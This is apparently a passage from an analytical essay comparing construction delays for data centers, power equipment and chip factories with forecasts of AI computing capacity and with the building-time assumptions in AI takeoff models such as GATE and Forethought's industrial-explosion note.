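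Both the grid and the data center need transformers, which raise or lower the voltage. The average wait for one rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. In the second quarter of 2025, the wait was 128 weeks for the large transformers in substations and 144 weeks for those that connect power plants to the transmission grid, according to a later Wood Mackenzie survey reported in Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. The wait for switchgear, which switches and protects circuits, was 44 weeks.

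Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told Power Magazine that there is no shortage. He said he could deliver a standard substation transformer in 12 to 14 months, and that utilities wait longer because they buy only from familiar manufacturers. Tarver profits when utilities buy from other manufacturers, and his estimate excludes the wait before the engineering drawings are approved. But some suppliers could still be much faster than the survey's average of 128 weeks, so a buyer with flexible purchasing rules may have a shorter wait.

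The queue for gas turbines is longer. Jaffe (2026) lists backlogs of 116 GW at GE Vernova, 69 GW at Siemens Energy and 35 GW at Mitsubishi, whose figure covers only large turbines. Siemens Energy's lead times are three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). GE Vernova was already taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*).

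GE Vernova expected its turbine production to reach an annual rate of 20 GW in the third quarter of 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030 (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026). If output rises steadily between those targets, the company will deliver about 113 GW from July 2026 to the end of 2030 and finish its 116 GW backlog in early 2031. If output stays at 20 GW a year, the backlog will last until the spring of 2032. Even 20 GW would be a large increase, because the company shipped only 3 GW in the quarter it reported in July, an annual rate of 12 GW. Plans that rely on getting a turbine in 2031 therefore also depend on GE Vernova expanding its factories on time.

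The gas turbine backlog could also shrink. Only 53 GW of it is firm orders, which the planned output would clear by late 2028. The other 63 GW is reservations, and some buyers may drop out, as developers of speculative data centers do. But many have gone ahead so far, converting 10 GW of reservations into firm orders in a single quarter. Siemens Energy thinks demand could stay high through 2035 (Penrod 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

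New transformer factories should also help. Siemens Energy plans to start production in North Carolina in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy expects its plant in Virginia to be the largest in the country by 2028. These factories are construction projects too, so they could open late.

### Projects that keep to budget can still be slow

Average cost overruns range from almost nothing for solar farms to 120% for nuclear plants, with transmission lines and fossil-fuel plants much closer to solar. These figures leave out the years before the final investment decision. Gallino notes that a new transmission line needs years of permitting before construction. If the owner commits only after the permits arrive, the line can finish on budget and on schedule ten years after it was proposed.

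Solar farms can be quick to build, but they need grid connections and transformers. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* attributes the surge in demand for transformers at power plants to the growth of renewable energy, and reports that waits for transformers are causing delays and cancellations. A solar farm also averages much less than its rated output over a full day. If it averages 25%, a data center that draws 100 MW around the clock needs 400 MW of panels, plus enough storage for the night.

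Epoch AI estimates that a large power plant has a lead time of two to three years. American plants of 100 to 1,000 MW have historically taken two to six years to build, but Epoch AI expected demand from AI companies to overcome some of the bottlenecks. So far, that demand has made the queue for gas plants longer. Turbines alone take three years or more, so the estimate now looks too short for any buyer who has not already reserved a turbine.

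Nuclear plants have the largest average cost overrun of the four and a very long lead time. A reactor planned now is unlikely to be ready for a data center due to open before the mid-2030s, even if its builders avoid delays like those at Olkiluoto 3 and Flamanville 3. Restarting a closed reactor is quicker, but few closed reactors are suitable.

### Ways round the grid

Some developers run gas turbines on site until a grid connection is ready. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, doubling the price of turbines costs such a site $168 million, slightly less than a three-month delay does. An owner would therefore gain by paying double to receive turbines three months sooner. However, outbidding other buyers mostly changes who gets the next turbine. Total supply increases only if manufacturers respond to higher prices by expanding.

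Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, avoid the wait for turbines. They also emit less, which makes an air permit easier to get, and manufacturers produce them as standard modules. But they still need gas, so a missing pipeline can delay them as much as it would delay a turbine, as happened at Oracle's campus in New Mexico. Both kinds of on-site plant also need switchgear.

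Batteries can supply power for a few hours when the grid is short of it, and then must recharge. A 100 MW battery that lasts four hours holds 400 megawatt-hours, one-sixth of what a 100 MW data center uses in a day. It can help a site through an evening peak but can't replace a missing power plant.

Owners can also agree to use less electricity when the grid is under strain. Suppose a grid operator could connect a 100 MW data center a year early if the data center shut down for 50 hours a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that such a site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, so the lost hours would cost about $14 million a year. Over twelve years, the losses would total about $164 million, far less than the cost of a one-year delay. The calculation assumes that the data center can stop and restart without other losses, and that the operator never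 needs it to shut down for more than 50 hours a year.

It is hard to promise how many hours a data center can run in a region with too few power plants. Gallino reports that under PJM's planned reforms, data centers without their own power supply will lose power first in an emergency, before households. If the shortfall keeps growing, a data center that accepts this condition may open on time but run for fewer hours than its owner planned, which a count of open data centers would not show.

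### Chip factories

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. In its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. Epoch AI gives a total of four to five years, including permits. During the ramp-up, engineers install machines in the finished building and reduce the share of faulty chips. Construction of TSMC's second Arizona fab was complete by April 2026, but volume production will not begin until the second half of 2027.

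The table below compares six fabs. The first targets come from the companies' original announcements.

| Fab | First target for production | Actual or latest date | Announced cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first | 2024 | Late 2024 | $12 billion at first; now part of a $265 billion site |
| TSMC Arizona, second | 2026 | Second half of 2027 | Part of the same site |
| Intel Ohio, first | 2025 | 2030 or 2031 | $20 billion, later $28 billion, for two fabs |
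| Samsung Taylor, Texas | Second half of 2024 | 2026, in Samsung's 2025 plan | $17 billion at first; about $37 billion with a second fab and other additions |
| TSMC Kumamoto, Japan, first | Late 2024 | Late 2024 | $7 billion, later $8.6 billion |
| TSMC Kumamoto, second | End of 2027 | 2028 | More than $20 billion for both fabs |

Most of the cost increases came from work the companies added, so they are not overruns. TSMC's Arizona site now costs 22 times its first budget, but it will have many more fabs than first planned. Intel's increase in Ohio is closer to an overrun, because the cost of the same two fabs rose 40%, from $20 billion (Axios, *Intel's Ohio One project delayed until at least 2030*, 2025) to $28 billion (Manufacturing Dive). Without a breakdown, it isn't clear how much of that increase came from inflation or more expensive equipment.

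The first Kumamoto fab met its original date. TrendForce reports that volume production began in late 2024 with a good yield (the share of chips that work). This is encouraging, but the fab isn't closely comparable to an AI chip factory because it makes older kinds of chips, whose manufacturing problems TSMC had solved long before.

TSMC's schedule in Taiwan is even faster. In April 2026 it announced a new fab in Tainan for 3-nanometer chips, an advanced type used for AI, with volume production due in the first half of 2027. That is at most 15 months later, much less than the two to three years Wei gives for construction alone. TSMC must therefore have started well before the announcement or had a building it could use. Measuring lead times from announcements would make this fab seem faster to build than it is, though the same method makes many data centers look slow.

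Chip supply can also grow without new fabs. TSMC is converting machines in Tainan from 5-nanometer to 3-nanometer production and trying to get more wafers (the discs on which it makes chips) from its existing fabs. Epoch AI puts the lead time for a major upgrade at about two years, including 12 to 18 months to get new equipment, largely from the Dutch manufacturer ASML.

### Delays that companies choose

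Intel broke ground in Ohio in 2022 and planned to open the first fab in 2025, according to Global Construction Review. The fab will now take eight or nine years instead of three, about 2.7 to 3 times as long as planned. That is far worse than the average for large dams, but Intel says it chose much of the delay. In its *Ohio One Construction Timeline Update*, Intel told employees that it would build more slowly to manage its money responsibly, and would speed up if customer demand warranted it.

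Samsung reportedly slowed its Texas fab for a similar reason, a lack of customers. By contrast, when TSMC announced in 2023 that its first Arizona fab would open in 2025 instead of 2024, it blamed a shortage of workers who could install the equipment. Production still began in late 2024.

Companies have a motive to describe a delay as a prudent choice. One test is whether they build faster when demand recovers. TSMC did so in Arizona, moving its second fab forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027 after American customers urged it to hurry, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). The new date is still later than the original target of 2026. Intel kept its 2031 date for Ohio even though its revenue rose 25% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to WYSU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026).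 This is only weak evidence against Intel's explanation, because company-wide revenue doesn't show whether anyone has ordered chips from Ohio.

The distinction affects how much to correct a new fab's schedule. If AI companies keep buying every chip they can get, a manufacturer has little reason to slow down on purpose, so an uplift that included Intel's entire delay would be too large. A forecast that allows for a fall in demand should include deliberate delays, which can outlast the fall. For example, Intel decided in 2025 to build a fab slowly, so TSMC's customers can't get chips from it in 2027.

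TSMC also keeps its schedule flexible. In its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), it added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona. When analysts asked for the schedule, Wei said there was a plan but not a firm one, because the timing depends mostly on the market and customers' demand. An outside forecaster who assigns the $265 billion to particular years is guessing at decisions TSMC has not made.

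### Packaging and memory

To turn a finished wafer into working AI chips, the manufacturer has to mount each processor next to stacks of fast memory and wire them together, a step called advanced packaging. In July 2026 Wei said that TSMC's tight packaging capacity was limiting its customers' growth. He welcomed a competing packaging technology because more packaging elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers. A forecast of AI chip output based only on the number of wafers would therefore have been too high in 2026.

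Memory comes mostly from other companies. Wei joked in the same call that he was jealous of a memory maker's gross margin of 86%, compared with TSMC's 68%. Margins that high suggest that memory is scarce, though they don't show how many AI chips are delayed for lack of it. TSMC's 3-nanometer fabs also make the bottom layer of some memory stacks, so a shortage of 3-nanometer capacity can hold up both the processor and its memory.

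TSMC uses its own judgment to reduce its customers' combined forecast when it decides how much to build. Wei believes that each customer gives an honest forecast, but said that "all the truth together is not a truth". If three cloud companies each expect to win half the market, their orders add up to 150% of it. TSMC also checks the progress of AI data centers so that its chips won't end up in storage. These precautions protect TSMC from building too much, but if the customers turn out to be right, the industry will be short of chips for years.

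### When a project needs everything at once

Suppose a campus needs buildings, power and chips, and each has a 70% chance of being ready by the planned date. If their delays are independent, the chance that all three are ready is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. For the whole campus to have a 70% chance, each part would need about an 89% chance. Many people would call a date realistic if the supplier had an even chance of meeting it. With three such dates, the campus would have a 12.5% chance of opening on time.

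Delays are unlikely to be completely independent. Strong demand lengthens the queues for electricians, turbines and chips at the same time. Wars can have the same effect. TSMC said in April that the conflict in the Middle East could raise the prices of its chemicals, and Taiwan's government had to secure gas for the island's power stations. Suppose each of three parts has a 90% chance of being on time in a calm period and a 50% chance in a strained one. If the two kinds of period are equally likely, each part has a 70% chance overall. The chance that all three are on time is then 43%, compared with 34% if delays were completely independent and 70% if they always coincided.

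The delay also gets longer, because the campus has to wait for whichever part is last. The table below assumes independent delays of invented but plausible lengths.

| Outcome | Each part | Whole campus |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 70% | 34% |
| Six months late | 20% | 39% |
| Eighteen months late | 10% | 27% |
| Average delay | 3 months | 7.2 months |

The campus would be late about two-thirds of the time, even though each supplier usually delivers on time. A planner who checked only the suppliers' records could therefore wrongly conclude that the plan is sound. Allowing for each supplier's average delay of three months would not be enough, because the campus is more than seven months late on average. No one in this example is biased or dishonest; the plan is too optimistic because it assumes that the whole project is as reliable as each of its parts.

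For the same reason, a correction for overruns can be too large. Suppose the halls are due to take 24 months but run 34% over, the average delay Ansar reported, so they are ready after about 32 months. If the turbines arrive after 36 months, the campus opens then whether or not the halls are late. Adding the halls' eight-month delay to the wait for the turbines would give 44 months, which is eight months too long. It is better to estimate a date for each part and use the latest, allowing for the chance that another part finishes even later.

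The industry's total capacity depends partly on whether chips can be moved between sites. In a hypothetical group of 100 campuses, halls are ready at 70, power is ready at 70, and there are chips for 70, all independently. If every chip must stay with the campus that ordered it, only about 34 campuses can open. But owners can send chips from a late site to one that is ready, so about 49 can open, because that many have both halls and power and there are enough chips for all of them. Multiplying the three probabilities would therefore underestimate total capacity, and assuming that 70 campuses will open because each supplier met 70% of its orders would overestimate it.

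## Forecasts of total AI computing capacity against what was built

The world can get as much computing power as forecasters expected even if many data centers open late, so forecasts of the total need to be tested separately. The most detailed is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, the scenario of very fast AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Dean predicted the number of AI chips, the spending on AI data centers and the power they would need in each year to 2027. He measured chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Dean expected the world's stock to grow from 10 million H100e in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, multiplying by about 2.25 each year.

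This calculation starts from the supply of chips and does not use data center opening dates. TSMC had announced that it would expand advanced packaging capacity by a factor of 1.6 a year. Dean guessed that TSMC would double it each year, then lowered the factor to 1.65 because newer chips are harder to package. Dean treated memory the same way. Dean expected better chip designs to add another factor of 1.35 a year, in line with the past trend.

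The table sets Dean's figures and several company plans beside what happened. Some of the outcomes are rough conversions or projections, explained below.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome or latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in existence, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e (Dean) | About 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| AI chips in existence, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e (Dean) | About 53 million sold, if recent growth continues |
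| Power for AI data centers, end of 2025 | 15 GW (Dean) | 22–27 GW for all chips sold |
| AI data center spending, 2025 | $400 billion (Dean) | $330–580 billion |
| AI data center spending, 2026 | $600 billion (Dean) | $590 billion to $1 trillion |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2025 | $320 billion (companies, early 2025) | About $413 billion |
| The same four companies, 2026 | At least $640 billion (January 2026) | $720–740 billion (October 2026) |
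| OpenAI's computing costs, 2025 | $12.5–16 billion (Dean) | $16 billion |
| OpenAI's computing costs, 2026 | $30–40 billion (Dean) | $50 billion planned |
| OpenAI's data center capacity, 2027 | "Low double-digit" GW (OpenAI) | 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 |

Most of the outcomes are above the forecasts, and none clearly shows that a forecast was too high.

### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, 11% more than Dean predicted. Not all of these chips were running. If a chip takes one quarter to install, about 16 million were in use, 11% below the forecast. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were in use, 33% below it. Dean called the chips "available", which could mean running, but chips sold are the better comparison because Dean's total adds up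 each year's production, apparently minus some old chips.

The two counts use nearly the same unit. Dean multiplied a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares 8-bit operations. The two methods usually agree because a chip typically performs half as many operations per second on numbers with twice as many bits.

An 11% difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the count. Most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges for individual chips span a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that in March 2026 it cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* counts a Trainium2 as about two-thirds of an H100, so the cut removed 0.7 million H100e, a third of the gap between forecast and outcome. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip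 Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million, which made Dean's forecast of 18 million look too high, but the January data probably missed the last quarter of 2025.

On Epoch AI's figures, Dean's forecast considerably underestimated growth, but it came close to the outcome because it also started from too large a stock, which partly offset that error. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which implies about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024. Dean started from 8.5 million and expected the stock to grow by a factor of 2.1. Applying the same growth to 6.7 million would have given a forecast of 14 million, and the outcome was about 40% higher than that.

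Dean's figure for the end of 2026 also looks too low. The tripling means manufacturers sold about 13 million H100e in 2025. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that quarterly additions had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, manufacturers would add 33 million in 2026 and bring the total to about 53 million, with roughly 42 million running if installation takes one quarter. Growth may be slowing, though the evidence is not statistically significant. But sales of 20 million would bring the total to Dean's 40 million, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Google's chips alone contributed 2 million in the third quarter.

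### Spending

By early 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had announced plans to spend a total of $320 billion that year. AI Prophecy Index, a website that scores predictions partly with AI, puts the outcome at about $413 billion, apparently for the same four companies. The website is a weak source, but other figures support its estimate. Its 2024 total of $224 billion is close to the $226 billion in Dean's data. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives figures that imply $250 billion for 2024. Applying the 70% growth that Epoch AI reports for the largest cloud companies would bring that to $425 billion in 2025.

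The four companies' combined spending plans for 2026 rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July. According to Fitzgerald, they had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. To meet their October guidance, they would need to spend another $205–225 billion in the last quarter, about as much as they spent in the third.

Analysts' totals can look higher because they include more items. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) reports a July estimate from the data firm FactSet of nearly $800 billion for 2026. That estimate includes finance leases and customers' prepayments, so it could still be right even if the companies spend exactly what they planned.

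Comparing Dean's spending forecast with the companies' totals requires a rougher conversion, because the forecast covers AI data centers worldwide, while the totals include warehouses and ordinary servers but leave out all other builders. Epoch AI estimates that these four companies and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Dean expected the four to spend 57% of their 2025 budgets on AI servers. If the four spent that share on AI and accounted for 71% of the world's AI spending, the world total was about $330 billion in 2025 and will be $590 billion in 2026. If they spent their entire budgets on AI, the totals are $580 billion and $1.03 trillion. Dean's forecast of $400 billion for 2025 is well inside this range, but the forecast of $600 billion for 2026 is near the bottom. The 2026 forecast was probably too low, since Epoch AI expects AI capital spending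 to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026.

Physical capacity is a better test of a forecast than spending, because spending can exceed the forecast even when capacity does not. Suppose a company plans to buy 4 million H100e at $25,000 each. If the price rises by 30%, it spends $130 billion instead of $100 billion for the same number of chips. According to Epoch AI, the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, though purchase prices may have moved differently. Dean's figures for 2026 work out at $24,000 per H100e produced. A trillion dollars for 33 million H100e would be about $30,000 each, so spending 67% above the forecast would have bought only 32% more computing power. Some of that money also pays for buildings that will open later.

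### Power

Dean allowed 15 GW for 18 million H100e, or about 830 watts each. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts that to 1.7 million H100e, or about 1,100 watts each. At that rate, 20 million H100e would need 22 GW.

A second estimate is higher. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives over 10 GW for the January count of chips. Epoch AI normally counts only the chips' own maximum draw, and a data center needs roughly twice as much, so the total is about 1,300 watts per H100e, or 27 GW for 20 million. Both estimates depend on Epoch AI's assumptions about the mix of chips, so neither is a measurement. But both imply that Dean underestimated the power needed, mainly because each unit of computing takes more electricity than the forecast allowed for.

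Gigawatts are a better measure of construction than H100e, because more efficient chips raise the H100e total even if no more data centers are built. The 12 to 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 would have needed 13 to 21 GW. So the data centers already in use then probably had about as much power as Dean expected all the chips to need.

It is too early to tell whether OpenAI will meet its own target. If "low double-digit" means 12 GW at the end of 2027, its capacity has to grow from 1.9 GW by a factor of 2.5 a year, slower than the factor of about three a year since 2023. At that rate, OpenAI would have 4.8 GW at the end of 2026, slightly less than the 5 to 6 GW some outside forecasters expected.

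### How late projects can add up to an accurate total

A trend fitted to past data center openings already includes past delays, so delays push total capacity below the trend only if they get longer. If capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, an extra three months of delay leaves the total 20% below the trend. Growth then continues at the old rate unless delays keep getting longer.

Delayed capacity also still gets built. Suppose builders promise 5 GW for one year and 10 GW for the next, and 30% of each year's capacity slips by a year. In the second year they open 8.5 GW, made up of 7 GW on time and 1.5 GW delayed from the first year. That is 15% less than they promised for the second year, but a forecaster who expected 8 GW would still have been too cautious.

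Builders can offset delays by starting more projects than they need. A company that wants ten halls by December, each with a 70% chance of being ready, can start 15 and expect ten or eleven to be ready. Something similar happened across the industry in SynMax's test, where half of the listed capacity was late but unlisted projects made up most of the gap.

Buyers can also switch sites. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic got computing power without waiting for a new building, but the deal added nothing to the world total. OpenAI spreads its demand across sites too. At the end of 2025, its Stargate site in Abilene had 211 MW of power for computers, according to Epoch AI, about a ninth of OpenAI's total capacity.

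Errors about individual companies can cancel out in the same way. The table adds the gains Dean expected in 2025 to each company's starting stock and compares the results with Epoch AI's later estimates.

| Company | Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.0 million H100e | About 5 million |
| Meta | 2.7 million | 2.3 million |
| xAI | 1.5 million | 0.6–0.7 million |

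Dean relied on xAI's announcement that it would spend around $30 billion on AI servers, but xAI ended the year with less than half of the expected computing power. Google had about a million H100e more than expected, which roughly made up for xAI's shortfall, so the error for xAI hardly affected the total. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch AI's figure for xAI covers chips in use, while the other two cover chips sold.

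Delays do have some effect on planned spending. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it. The cut was 3% of Microsoft's budget and less than 1% of the four companies' total.

### How much one boom can prove

Data centers take so long to build that most of the sites that opened in 2025 must already have been under construction when Dean published the forecast in April of that year. The December total was therefore fairly easy to forecast. The rows of the first table are also far from independent. Chips, power and spending all rise with demand for AI, so the ten rows are closer to one observation than to ten.

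Predictions of fast growth look good during a boom. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted that AI investment would accelerate toward a trillion dollars. By mid-2026, investment was ahead of those projections, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*. But trends from the same boom have also been misleading. Quarterly additions of computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Extrapolating that rate would have predicted 36 times as much new capacity two years later, whereas growth of 2.5 times a year gives about six times as much.

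Funding could also run short. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by the five largest cloud companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then need lenders or investors, who may stop funding them if AI revenue disappoints. The 2025 results don't show how well forecasts would hold up if that happened.

AI 2027 has so far predicted computing capacity more accurately than AI progress as a whole. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which created the scenario, judged computing capacity to be mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. It estimated that progress across all its measures was at about 65% of the predicted speed. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised that estimate to between 70% and 90%, after removing the late-2025 computing predictions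 from the comparison.

One year's result is enough to show that a total need not fall far short just because many of its projects are late, but it can't show that forecasts of AI capacity are generally unbiased. The end of 2027 will be a harder test for Dean's forecast, because much of the capacity due by then depends on decisions made after April 2025. If the total is 53 million H100e at the end of 2026, manufacturers must sell another 47 million in 2027, about 1.4 times the projected sales for 2026, to reach 100 million.

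## What AI takeoff models assume about construction

Dean's forecast of AI chips ends in 2027, but takeoff models extend further, to a period when AI speeds up research, industry or both. They range from models that require hardly any new buildings to ones in which an entire industrial economy has to copy itself. How much planners' optimism could bias a model depends on its construction times, the source of those figures, and the kind of claim the author makes.

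An upper bound is a limit that growth can't exceed under stated conditions. A conditional result is what would happen if certain conditions held, such as the full automation of labor. A forecast is what the author expects to happen, so it has to allow for the chance that the conditions fail. Optimistic building times are therefore a mistake in a forecast, but they don't invalidate an upper bound. Suppose an engineer calculates that a crew could lay at most 10 km of track a month, that it would lay 6 km if every delivery came on time, and that it will probably lay 4 km. A history of late railways is a reason to doubt the 4 km forecast, but not the 10 km limit, which only a faster crew could disprove.

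### Davidson's model and its critics

Davidson's 2023 framework does not include construction time. A modeler can still account for it indirectly by assuming that spending will grow about as fast as it did when companies had to wait for their buildings. That assumption is less safe now that AI companies are larger. According to Epoch AI, labs that spent less than $30 million on compute could rent it with almost no lead time, so their past growth may not reflect construction delays.

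By a rough calculation, a large slowdown in construction would add about a quarter to the time needed to cross Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude. *GATE* (2025), a paper on Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, cites estimates that better algorithms have raised effective compute by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5 times. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. If both rates continued and the largest training runs used a constant share of the chips, crossing the gap would take about 4.6 years. If construction slowed so much that the stock only doubled each year, it would take 5.7 years. Neither figure includes any help that AI gives to research along the way.

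Epoch AI uses this approach but has also published some of the clearest criticism of it. *GATE* borrows Davidson's assumption that AI can do more kinds of work as its training compute grows, and then lists weaknesses that apply to both models. A single measure of effective compute doesn't separate algorithms that do existing work with less compute from those that make new work possible. It also leaves out the difficulty of getting many chips to work together. The paper cites Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, who found that moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 operations. Davidson's median estimate for training AI that can do all human work was 10^36 operations. Even if better algorithms cut that by a factor of 10,000, it would still be 10^32, which is above that range. If the limit is real, the size of a single training run could stop growing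 even if every data center opened on time.

### GATE treats delay as a cost

In GATE, an imaginary planner decides how much of the world's output to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and ordinary capital. More compute automates more tasks, which raises output and pays for more compute.

*GATE* sets building time at two years, based on a study of 635 chip factories from 1990 to 2020. Those factories took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. These are actual durations, so they already include construction delays, but they omit the time needed to get permits and to reach full output. TSMC now needs three to five years to build a factory and ramp up production.

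The planner never has to wait those two years, however. New compute is available as soon as the planner pays for it, and the difficulty of building quickly appears only as a higher price. If the planner adds new compute at a yearly rate of x times the existing stock, each unit costs

((1 + ax)^χ − 1) / (χax)

times as much as it would if the stock grew very slowly. By default, the timescale a is two years and the exponent χ is 4.

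| Compute added per year, as a share of the stock | Cost per unit, compared with very slow growth |
|---|---|
| 25% | 2.0 times |
| 50% | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 10 times |
| 200% | 39 times |

Epoch AI chose an exponent of 4 as a judgment, because it expects chip supply to be harder to expand than ordinary capital. The paper allows exponents from 3 to 5 and timescales from one to four years. Within those ranges, adding 100% of the stock per year costs from 2.3 to 156 times the slow-growth price.

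The model's defaults seem to penalize fast growth too heavily, judging by 2025. A chip stock that triples in a year needs additions at a rate of at least 110%, which under the defaults should have made each chip about 12 times as expensive as under slow growth. But spending on AI data centers was roughly $25,000 to $45,000 for each H100-equivalent sold, close to the $30,000 to $40,000 that the paper gives as the price of one H100. That price may already have included a large scarcity premium. If it did not, the model overstates the cost of building fast, whereas planners usually understate costs.

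The model, however, underestimates how long construction takes. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the model's best plan for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, 50 times the $500 billion announced for Stargate. No amount of money spent in 2025 could have opened many new chip factories that year, but the model doesn't include that limit. It also predicts economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely.

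To moderate these results, Epoch AI added three optional features: companies that can't capture all the benefits of their research, investors who are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers who can't change jobs. With all three included, the model's economy still grows by 12% a year once AI can do 40% of tasks. None of the three concerns construction, and the paper leaves explicit limits on electricity, chip manufacturing and infrastructure to future work.

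In the model's documentation, Epoch AI describes GATE's outputs as conditional forecasts and its numerical predictions as unreliable. Epoch AI's announcement, *GATE* (2025), adds that AI in the model can replace workers at every task without robots or other equipment, so the model leaves out a great deal of construction. A reader can reasonably conclude from GATE that investment in AI could be worth far more than companies now spend, but can't rely on the model for dates.

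### Takeoffs driven by software

Construction matters least in a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems repeatedly improve AI software while the number of chips barely grows. An improved algorithm can run on every existing chip at once, but a better chip design helps only after a factory has made the chips. GATE can't represent such a takeoff realistically because, as Potlogea and Ho note, software would improve that quickly in the model only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000% a year.

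How far software alone could take AI is very uncertain. *GATE* assumes by default that software can still improve by a factor of 10,000, within a range from 50 to 100 million, and calls this figure highly speculative. A factor of 10,000 happens to equal Davidson's entire gap, so better software could close it without any new data centers. If software could improve by a factor of only 50, chips would have to supply the remaining factor of 200, and construction would matter a great deal.

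The AI Futures Project's estimate of a year and a half, starting from fully automated software engineering, is one of these mostly software-driven forecasts. It still depends on some construction, because researchers need chips for experiments. But most of the data centers AI could use in those 18 months would already be under construction at the start. An uplift for overruns would apply only to the capacity due in those months, not to machines already running.

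### Robots that build robots

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses the intelligence explosion and the industrial explosion in separate sections. An industrial explosion is growth in which robots and factories produce more robots and factories, so the speed of construction largely determines the speed of growth. Davidson and Hadshar examine it in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They expect it to start after the intelligence explosion and go more slowly, because a new AI system can run as millions of copies at once, while making millions of robots takes years.

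Davidson and Hadshar think AI could first raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers. They think robots would then take over, and they estimate in two ways how long the number of robots would take to double.

- American manufacturers own physical capital worth about twice what they produce in a year. If they made only more physical capital, it would double in roughly two years. Factories that ran day and night under better AI management could cut this to a year or less.
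- A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in five months. But to double that fast, builders would have to put up new factories in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then halve it because AI would also replace the paid planning and design work.

Construction time is only an adjustment in both calculations. Forethought estimates that a new factory takes one to two years to build, and treats the delay as minor because very ambitious factories take less than a year "when people are really trying". This judgment is based on the fastest projects, but the owners of most late projects were presumably also trying hard to finish quickly. An automated economy also needs chip factories and power plants, which take longer to build than an ordinary factory.

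The note also gives two initial doubling times, about a year in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix, and doesn't settle which to use. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to double one to five times before the doubling time halves. If it halves after three doublings, and those three take a year each, the next three take six months each, and there will be 64 times as many robots after four and a half years. If the first three take three years each, reaching the same number takes thirteen and a half years.

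The AI 2027 scenario also leads to a robot economy. Its chip forecast has done well so far, but that is weak evidence for its forecast of the later robots, which depend on factories that don't exist yet. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, names physical bodies and infrastructure as the main bottleneck once human-level AI exists in data centers. He still forecasts a rapid transformation, partly because competition between the United States and China would override normal caution. The record of overruns applies fully to this forecast. A race could remove some permit delays, which have held up data centers for years, but two countries expanding at once would compete for the same machines and materials.

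### An economy that copies itself

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026), which summarizes a longer technical series, makes the most detailed case for fast industrial growth. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. Binder starts with US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Aluminum smelters, for example, buy electricity and ore, and aircraft makers buy aluminum. Binder adds data on the equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out, then uses a method of John von Neumann's to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

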